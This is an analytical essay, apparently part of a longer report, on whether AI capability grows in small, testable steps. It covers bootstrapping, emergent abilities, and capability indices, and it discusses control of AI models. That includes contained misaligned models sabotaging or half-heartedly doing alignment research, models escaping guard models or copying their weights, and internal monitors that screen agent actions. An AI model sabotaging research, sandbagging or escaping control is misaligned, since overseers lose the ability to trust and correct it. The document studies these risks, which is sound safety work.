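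These numbers are useful for comparing strategies but are weak evidence of how likely a company is to lose control of a real system. Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and calculated the results for chains from them, assuming that the steps are independent. They note that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. The models were also playing roles assigned by their prompts, and no human could step in after a guard lost.

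A more basic problem with the calculation is that it lets a model become the next guard just after a guard has stopped it from escaping, even though being stopped does not make the model trustworthy.

### Bootstrapping

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues address this problem with *bootstrapping*, in which aligned AI systems design later systems and align them better than people would. They expect this to matter if anyone builds superintelligence, because automated researchers may have made human ones obsolete by then. Burns and colleagues had already called bootstrapping a long-standing idea in alignment research, and they ran a small test of it with their chains of intermediate models.

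The plan's first line of defense is to train a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. The second is to contain the model with monitoring and access controls in case the training has failed. Shah and colleagues argue that only successful training makes bootstrapping possible, because an aligned model will try its best to align the next one. A misaligned model that is contained might sabotage the work, and people may find alignment research hard to verify because it is novel. Even without sabotage, the model may make only a half-hearted effort, since controls that prevent severe harm don't make a model do good research.

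A developer that plans to bootstrap therefore needs a stronger safety claim than one that only wants to release a product. For many products, it may be enough that the model does no serious harm while the company watches it. Before handing over alignment research, the company would have to show that the model is really trying to make its successor safe, and a well-guarded model with other aims could pass many of the same tests. If the company gets this wrong once, the flawed model helps to shape the next one, and misalignment could compound from one generation to the next. Anthropic has also warned about this danger.

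Containment is still somewhat useful here. People can use a contained model's work wherever they can check it themselves, for instance by reproducing a bug it finds in a monitoring system. They would most want its advice on whether a new training method will give a stronger model the right aims, but that advice is much harder to use.

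## Why expect AI progress to be continuous?

If AI capability jumped from today's models to something far stronger, a developer would have no intermediate systems on which to test safety claims in small steps. Google DeepMind bases its plans on what Shah and colleagues call the *approximate continuity assumption*, that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

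The assumption is that AI progress is continuous relative to inputs, not calendar time. It would still hold if a company's inputs grew tenfold in a month and its models improved as much in that month as they used to in years.

### What the assumption allows

A developer that assumes progress is continuous can prepare for the abilities it foresees over the next few rounds of scaling and leave stronger ones for later. If the trend suggests that models will soon be good at hacking, the company can first get better at detecting misuse. If models may soon be able to copy their own weights out of the company, it can contain them more securely. It can also test its safety methods as capability rises and find the flaws that only stronger models expose. Without continuity, it would have to prepare for every possible ability at once.

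Shah and colleagues can tolerate sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They worry more about a jump that makes a model reliable than about a moderately large one, because the worst harms require complex plans, which an unreliable model will seldom complete.

The argument about reliability is only partly reassuring. A model with a 50 percent chance of passing each of ten stages finishes the plan about 0.1 percent of the time, while a model with a 90 percent chance finishes 35 percent of the time. But if the weaker model can try each stage up to five times, it finishes 73 percent of the time. So a moderate jump is tolerable mainly where a failed attempt raises an alarm or uses up the opportunity.

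### How often technologies jump

Shah and colleagues expect jumps in progress to be rare in any field where many people work hard on the same goal, because the work divides into many smaller problems. If the goal requires solving all of them, the unsolved ones limit overall progress. If the solutions can substitute for one another, progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, and a leap in one adds little to the total.

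*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than 100 years, and another five produced jumps of 10 to 100 years. For example, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over about a thousand years, but the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

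On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large jump. That is probably an overestimate for technology in general, because the group chose many trends that people already suspected of jumping. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. But if AI abilities behaved like these trends and jumped independently, a developer that tracked 50 abilities for ten years would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one large jump.

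Years of past progress are also a poor unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. Chess programs once made a little over five years' progress in a single advance, which is small compared with a century. But ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. A five-year jump in general AI would break any chain of small steps, yet it would be too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity on Grace's list.

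However, the DeepMind assumption is about progress relative to inputs, and some jumps that look large over time look smaller by that measure. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. The historical record therefore supports the assumption only indirectly.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds for AI, jumps will tend to be followed by faster progress, so a developer that has just seen one should take smaller steps for a while.

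### Smooth averages and uneven tasks

Language models have improved fairly predictably on broad collections of tasks. Shah and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who extrapolated scores on such collections to models with ten times as much training computation and was off by up to 20 percentage points. That margin is still wide, since a model forecast to score 60 percent could score anywhere from 40 to 80.

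Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used small models to predict the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 17 tasks. The prediction was within one percentage point of the actual rate and took a twentieth of the computation needed to train the larger model.

Their predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26 to 82 percent of the true rate, depending on the training data. If the true rate were 30 percent, the largest of these errors would be about 25 percentage points. Such surprises can be hard to see in an average, because if one of 17 abilities jumped by 50 points, the average would rise by only about 3.

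Gadre and colleagues picked the 17 tasks from a list of 46 because at least one small model already scored ten points above chance on each. This sensibly reduced noise, but developers most need forecasts of dangerous abilities that their current models don't show at all.

The prediction also depended on having a model fairly close to the target. Leaving out the largest of the six models used to make it, which had 1.4 billion parameters, raised the relative error in the average from 0.05 to 10.64 percent. This is direct evidence for small steps, at least for predicting capability.

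Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for common factors behind the scores of 77 published models from 21 families. Three factors explained about 97 percent of the variation, and the first alone explained nearly 80 percent. With a single factor, their model comes down to two equations:

*S* = *θ* log *C* + *ν*

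*Y* = *σ*(*βS* + *α*)

Here *C* is the computation used in training, *S* is the model's underlying capability and *Y* is its accuracy on a task. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are constants estimated from data. Each doubling of computation adds the same amount to *S*. Accuracy stays near its minimum at first, then climbs steeply and levels off.

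Ruan and colleagues published predictions in May 2024 and compared them with 20 newer models in September. The predictions held up, even for tasks on which other researchers had reported sudden jumps. This is some of the best evidence for continuity, because nobody could have fitted the predictions to models that did not yet exist.

However, the constants *θ* and *ν* are specific to a family of models, and a new training method may require new ones. Shah and colleagues accept that a very different method could bring a sudden improvement, though they think this is unlikely.

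### Emergent abilities

The main evidence against continuity comes from tasks on which small models seem to make no progress and larger ones suddenly succeed. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

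A safety claim based on what a model can't do may not hold for its successor. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a larger model without the changes they had proposed, later beat chance. A company that had relied on their explanation to claim that its next model would also lack the ability would have been wrong.

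Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Symbols right | Perfect answers |
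|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily, but the share of perfect answers barely changes at first and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the models in the first two rows would each probably get none right, so the second would seem no better than the first. A test that gave partial credit would show the improvement.

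Wei and colleagues had anticipated this argument that scoring explains the jumps. On six tasks, they found that models gave increasing probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. They still called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where models don't have to get a long answer exactly right. But classification is also scored as all or nothing, and Shah and colleagues report that progress there also looks more gradual with a smoother score.

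In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later found that performance on some tasks improved only once *pre-training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. This happened whether or not the score was continuous, so smoother scoring does not remove every jump. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so a developer may be able to judge the size of its step better from the loss than from the number of parameters.

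*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports repeatedly training models to do addition, using different random seeds. The results formed two separate clusters, even under a continuous score. The average over many runs can still rise gradually, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. But that average is little help to a company that trains its largest model once, because the model may land in either cluster.

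Abrupt changes can also occur within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed sharply at about the same time, while the usual loss curve showed no sign of the change. A developer who knows what to measure can look for such changes by testing intermediate versions of a model.

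Sometimes the threshold is built into the model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the scoring would not remove this jump in performance, but someone who knew how many layers each difficulty requires could predict it.

The debate was still open in November 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviewed the evidence. It concluded that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers cannot yet tell which changes in behavior reflect real changes inside a model.

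### How large the jumps are

Shah and colleagues' argument doesn't require every task to improve smoothly. On most tasks with reported jumps, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few leaps from chance to above 90 percent, including GPT-3 on math word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip up language models. Both leaps took roughly a tenfold increase in training computation or more. But training computation for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes only about 20 months.

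Whether continuous progress looks like a jump depends on how much training computation increases from one model to the next. Suppose an ability follows the S-shaped curve and climbs from 5 to 95 percent accuracy over a tenfold increase in computation. A company that trains its next model with ten times the computation sees the whole climb at once. A company that doubles the computation each time sees 5 percent, then 24, 65 and 91, so it gets a warning that the first company doesn't.

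Shah and colleagues concede that smoother scores may not be enough to support their assumption. The all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, because a program that is 95 percent correct may not run. They doubt that developers can always predict this result from a smoother score, and suspect that researchers tend to find the smooth score only after seeing the jump.

The two scores in the table are easy to convert into each other because the answer has ten symbols and the errors are independent. Nobody has a similar formula for a cyberattack. A model that got each step right 90 percent of the time would succeed in 35 percent of attempts if the attack took ten steps, but only 12 percent if it took 20. A smooth score helps a safety claim only if the developer picks it in advance and knows roughly how it relates to the harm.

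### New abilities after release

A model can also gain abilities after its release. Academic studies usually vary model size and keep the prompts and supporting software fixed, but better prompts, tools or extra training can bring out new abilities at little expense. Some researchers attribute reported emergent abilities to such changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who trace them to a combination of examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

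Companies decide when to introduce their own techniques, so Shah and colleagues are more worried that an outsider will find a technique that works with ordinary access to a released model. Many users would then suddenly have abilities that no one had tested for safety. In effect, the current model with a new prompt would be a successor that nobody had made a safety claim about. Developers should say which techniques their testers tried and repeat the tests when better techniques appear.

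### Reasons to expect a jump

Progress toward general AI might be discontinuous even if progress in most technologies is not. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the main arguments for this. One is that a fairly small evolutionary change separated humans from much less successful relatives. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are unusually good at, so the human advantage does not necessarily mean that intelligence improves in jumps.

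Another argument for a large jump in AI progress is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea that somebody will suddenly find. AI Impacts answers that people have found many simple ideas before, and large jumps have still been rare.

A third argument for discontinuous progress is that a company can run a huge number of copies of a new system as soon as it exists. AI Impacts replies that each copy would usually replace software that was only slightly worse. That reply assumes the slightly worse software already exists, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts that. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing but considers the question open.

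Of the objections to continuity, Shah and colleagues take *threshold effects* most seriously. A model's reasoning might become coherent enough that many abilities appear at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, is a partial precedent. Wei and colleagues found that it beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues respond that overall performance with the technique still improves smoothly, and that thresholds are common in other technologies where jumps are rare.

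Grace's cases make that second response less convincing, because thresholds helped cause some of the largest jumps. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could already fly at 30 miles per hour, about the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Planes kept getting faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

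An AI system could get better at hacking for years and still fail to escape because it lacks one necessary skill. Testers would see no escapes until it acquired that skill, so they should measure the component skills as well as whether the system escapes. Grace argues that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have foreseen how suddenly intercontinental missiles would cut delivery times. Foreseeing a sudden change is harder with AI, since testers may not know which skill is missing.

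AI Impacts argues that if reaching a threshold is very valuable, companies will spend more to get there, and the extra cost will offset much of the gain. This may prevent a jump in economic value, but it doesn't make crossing the threshold any safer. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction, yet a single bomb could destroy a city.

### The takeoff dispute

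*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects it to be continuous but fast. According to *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?*, he expects AI to raise economic productivity and help with AI research, so the world economy will double in shorter and shorter periods.

Yudkowsky put more weight on processes that could suddenly change the rate of progress. Shah and colleagues list five factors from his writing in 2008:

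- cascades, in which one advance opens the way to others;
- cycles, in which a process feeds on its own output;
- insight, or new understanding that makes progress much easier;
- recursion, in which an AI improves its own design;
- unknown unknowns.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that takeoff could be very fast, but they disagree about what comes just before the most dangerous systems. Christiano thinks slightly weaker AI will already have changed the economy, and developers will have had a chance to learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks there could be a wide gap between the last system anyone tested and the first one able to overpower people.

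Many people concerned about AI risk have moved toward expecting a continuous takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that this shift reflects less confidence in a sudden jump, and that their basic assumptions have otherwise stayed much the same.

Shah and colleagues expect all five of Yudkowsky's factors to matter and accept that feedback could greatly speed up progress in calendar time. But they expect capability to keep pace with its inputs, because automated research would itself greatly increase one of those inputs, research effort.

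This makes the assumption harder to test, because research effort is not as easy to measure as computation. If a breakthrough produced a sudden jump, someone could always say afterward that a great deal of research effort had gone into it. To test the assumption, developers would have to decide in advance how to measure effort and how much progress they expect from it.

### Continuous does not mean slow

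In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which criticizes OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". It represents its author's views, not necessarily MIRI's. The author explains that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would have extrapolated from past data. But OpenAI also expected that within a few years AI would begin a transformation that would leave the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. The author finds that prediction reasonable but doubts that simple extrapolation could lead to it. The author also suspects that OpenAI was using "continuous" to suggest slow, gradual change, and argues that being able to predict an upheaval does not make it safe.

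Continuous progress can still be too fast for a developer to respond to. Suppose some measure of capability doubles in four years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The curve has no jumps, but the sixth doubling takes about six and a half weeks and the ninth less than six days. The sixth doubling and all later ones together would take only three months, the same as the detection lag in the earlier calculation. No real process could continue like this forever, but a developer that noticed a failure at the start of the sixth doubling could still be investigating it when capability was many times higher.

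MIRI's criticism doesn't refute the DeepMind assumption, which doesn't imply that progress will be slow. The testing method also still mostly works. If capability follows its inputs, a company can increase them a little, predict what the next system will be able to do, and check that prediction before increasing them again. But continuity doesn't guarantee enough time for the checks. Developers have to create that time by holding back computation and research, and a company can hold back only its own. Iterative deployment can therefore still test safety claims, but only if people control the pace.

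Giving AI systems more of the safety work, as Shah and colleagues plan, could make up some of the time, but it faces a bootstrapping problem. The MIRI author makes a related objection to OpenAI's plan to use powerful AI to solve alignment. Nobody knows how much capability that would take, how much would be enough to cause a catastrophe, or how far apart those levels are. If they are less than one step apart, the first system able to help could also be the first able to cause a catastrophe.

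## How large have the steps between recent systems been?

There is no scale that measures the distance between two AI systems in equal units. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that calling a new model a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. A higher test score usually shows that a model is better at whatever the test measures, so scores can put models in order. But one extra point may be a trivial improvement at one place on a test's scale and an enormous one at another.

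This complicates a strategy that depends on small steps. A developer can still use several imperfect measures, calculate how far the newest models are from the earlier trend on each, and closely examine where the measures disagree.

### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. For each AI agent, it then fits a curve of the chance of success against task length. The *50 percent time horizon* is the length at which that chance is one half.

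The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not the time an agent spends working, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also hides very uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

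On this measure, the size of a step is the ratio between two systems' results. Globaia, a data-visualization site, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, based on METR's data. METR's measurements of four models from the winter and spring of 2025–26 can be compared with that pace.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
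| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 17 h | – |

Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2. In that time, the best 50 percent horizon grew 1.8-fold, compared with the 1.35-fold the trend predicts, while the 80 percent horizon grew slightly less than predicted. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend line at 50 percent but well within the margin of error. OpenAI's step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex over the same weeks was about zero.

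Mythos Preview, two months later, was almost exactly on trend. That estimate is uncertain, because METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the measure is now of little use for more capable models. METR's list of updates up to May 2026 gives no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether the models of late 2026 are above the trend. Each evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, a large part of the time between some recent releases.

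### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Progress on several other measures sped up at about the same time, according to Epoch AI, although it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

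Since then the steps have been small. Between the end of March 2025 and June 2026 the record fell ten times, on average once every six weeks. The average drop was 1.8 points and the largest was 3.2. Steps within one company were more uneven. The table compares these steps with the change the overall trend would produce in the same number of days.

| Step | Days between releases | Change in ECI | Change expected at 14 points a year |
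|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 98 | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 28 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 84 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 49 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 111 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
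| Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 12 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

The last row compares models from two product lines, Opus and Fable, and Fable is the more capable class. Most of the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 came with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released between them.

Many of these steps are no larger than the error in measuring them. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 161.5, and its interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 158.7 to 164.4. So a company that wanted to limit each step to two points on this index could hardly tell whether it had done so.

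The best models stayed close to the trend line until the summer of 2026. Extending the line from GPT-5 at 14 points a year gives about 162 for June 2026, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. For November, the line gives about 168, but Globaia reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which puts the model roughly five months ahead of the trend. The difference between the two Fable scores is not a valid measure of the step between the models, because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models. GPT-4, for example, scored 126 in Epoch's summer figures and 122 in the version that Globaia used in November. One high score is also not enough to tell whether the pace has changed or one model was unusually good.

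The intervals between releases did not lengthen as the steps grew. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, 2026, 84 days after the release of Fable 5. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after that.

### Trager's doubt

Robert Trager suggested to Nolan in March 2025 that OpenAI's successive systems may differ too much for iterative deployment to work well. These figures make it possible to test that objection.

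Recent releases supported Trager's doubt when he expressed it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 6.7 points above the previous month's version of GPT-4o, and the full o1 added another 6.9 points three months later. OpenAI had taken 17 months to gain 3 points between the first GPT-4 and that version of GPT-4o. But none of the five OpenAI steps in the table reaches 4 points, so Trager's doubt about the size of the steps looks weaker now than it did then.

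The objection is still a good one about differences in kind. The o1 models were OpenAI's first to reason at length before answering, and a developer could not have learned from GPT-4o how to monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. The index rose 13.6 points, about a year of progress at the current pace, but it doesn't measure which safety lessons stopped applying. A future change of training method could move the score by only 2 points and still invalidate more of those lessons.

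### The Remote Labor Index

Benchmarks with clear answers may overstate progress on ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

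Which of these differences is larger depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or in odds (successes per failure). In percentage points, the difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 (20 points) is slightly larger than the difference between the best agent of 2025 and Opus 5.5 (18.5 points). But the odds increased about 2.6 times from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, compared with about ten times from the best agent of 2025 to Opus 5.5. An employer may care most about percentage points, while someone fitting the S-shaped curves that Ruan and colleagues used would work with odds.

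Three figures are too few to show whether Fable 5.2 lies above an earlier trend. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also belong to different lines that Anthropic sells side by side, so the 20-point difference between them is not a step from one system to its successor. The relevant predecessor would be Fable 5.1. The figures do show that within about a year the best agents went from failing nearly every project to completing two in five, and people will delegate much more to a system like that. A safety claim based on how people used agents in 2025 therefore covers less of how they use them now.

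### Do developers measure a change in the slope?

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that only sparse data connect the internal scores to the public ones, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to its models' scores before some date and another to those after it. The ratio of the two slopes measures how much progress has sped up.

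The estimated change in slope depends heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in scores on many evaluations. Anthropic estimated that the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86, if the break is at Opus 4.5. Moving the break to Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, gives a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 and a ratio of 4.28, but a line fitted to so short a period mostly reflects a single model.

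Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only about 1 point above it. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope calculation because it did not advance the company's frontier, which is the right choice for measuring what the company can build. But Mythos Preview was not generally available, so most customers got a model near the old trend while Anthropic already had one well above it. In September, Fable 5.1 was on the steeper line, which makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was a fluke.

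METR repeated the measurement from inside the company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

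The estimate fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR suggested the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier models looked worse than they were, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The test scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes further gains harder to see.

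If the yearly gain doubles, the step between releases also doubles unless the company releases twice as often. A model released ten weeks after its predecessor gains about 3 points at a rate of 15 points a year, and about 5.6 at 29 points a year. Anthropic would have to release a model every five weeks to bring the step back to about 3 points, which would leave half as much time to find problems in each model before releasing the next.

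Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In July 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report stated this with less certainty. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

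In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The indicator was at 1.97, and the measurement was too uncertain to say with confidence whether the company was above or below the threshold of 2. A threshold like this works better as a reason to start preparing early than as a precise alarm.

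### A small step on the index can be a large one in hacking

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days apart in 2026 and differ by less than 5 points on Epoch's index. But Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 percent of test attempts to find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks, while Fable 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent. A company could truthfully have claimed in May that its best public model seldom managed such attacks, but the same claim about its successor in June would have been badly wrong.

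This is consistent with continuous progress. A broad average doesn't change much when a single skill does. If success follows an S-shaped curve, the two models are on either side of its steep part, and a model halfway between them on the index would have succeeded about 46 percent of the time.

The missing intermediate model may have existed. Fable 5 was the first publicly available model of the Mythos class, but Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos Preview two months earlier. So part of the jump the public saw reflects what Anthropic chose to release, and its staff would have seen the skill sooner. Anthropic responded to the skill by giving Fable 5 stronger safeguards than Opus.

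Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, which it took as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. More disclosures are partly good news, since maintainers can fix the flaws they know about. But they also confirm that the skill measured by the test matters outside it.

A developer should therefore forecast each dangerous skill separately and set the step size by the one rising fastest. An index like Epoch's can help show that overall progress has sped up, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a successor is only slightly more dangerous.

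### Do public releases still show the frontier?

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult, and in some cases perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them.

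Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In one version of this proposal, outsiders would benefit through products in areas such as science, mathematics and business, without direct access to the strongest model.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. It said it may slow down or hold back even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model in order to improve security.

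The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from a version of Claude the company has kept for research, and OpenAI used an unreleased model to help solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mills also linked unreleased models to some of the year's most serious security incidents. Globaia notes that METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was higher than the one in the company's system card mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. A trend fitted only to public releases may therefore already be too low.

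When a company withholds a model, the public gets that model's improvement later, as part of a larger step. Suppose a company builds a new model every two months and each is 3 points better than the last. If it releases every model, the public sees steps of 3 points. If it withholds five in a row and releases the sixth, the public sees a step of 18 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and Fable 5. In the meantime, the company might release modest updates to its older models, so the public steps would look reassuringly small until the large one.

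The company itself never takes an 18-point step, because its staff use each model in turn. It can learn a lot from this, since internal use at this scale is a major deployment. According to Globaia, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000 before it ran. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer.

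Few public trials of a new model could match a billion decisions under continuous monitoring. But people saw only one in about 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so most of what the company learns depends on software sorting them correctly. Anthropic's engineers also have little reason to misuse the model as a criminal would, or to trust it as blindly as an inexperienced customer might. A claim that holds up inside the company has been tested only there, and the 18-point release would still be its first test elsewhere.

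### Who can check a claim about a model that nobody outside can use?

Thousands of outsiders can try to disprove a developer's claims about a public model, but only the developer and the people it invites in can test its claims about an internal one. METR's work at Anthropic is among the most thorough examples of such invited review so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and saw internal data on benchmarks, computation and use of AI. METR took no payment for this, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the organization as funded by donations.

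METR could publish its conclusions freely but not most of its reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

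Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could leave everyone less time for checking. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question, which puts them in a much weaker position than if they could run the model themselves.

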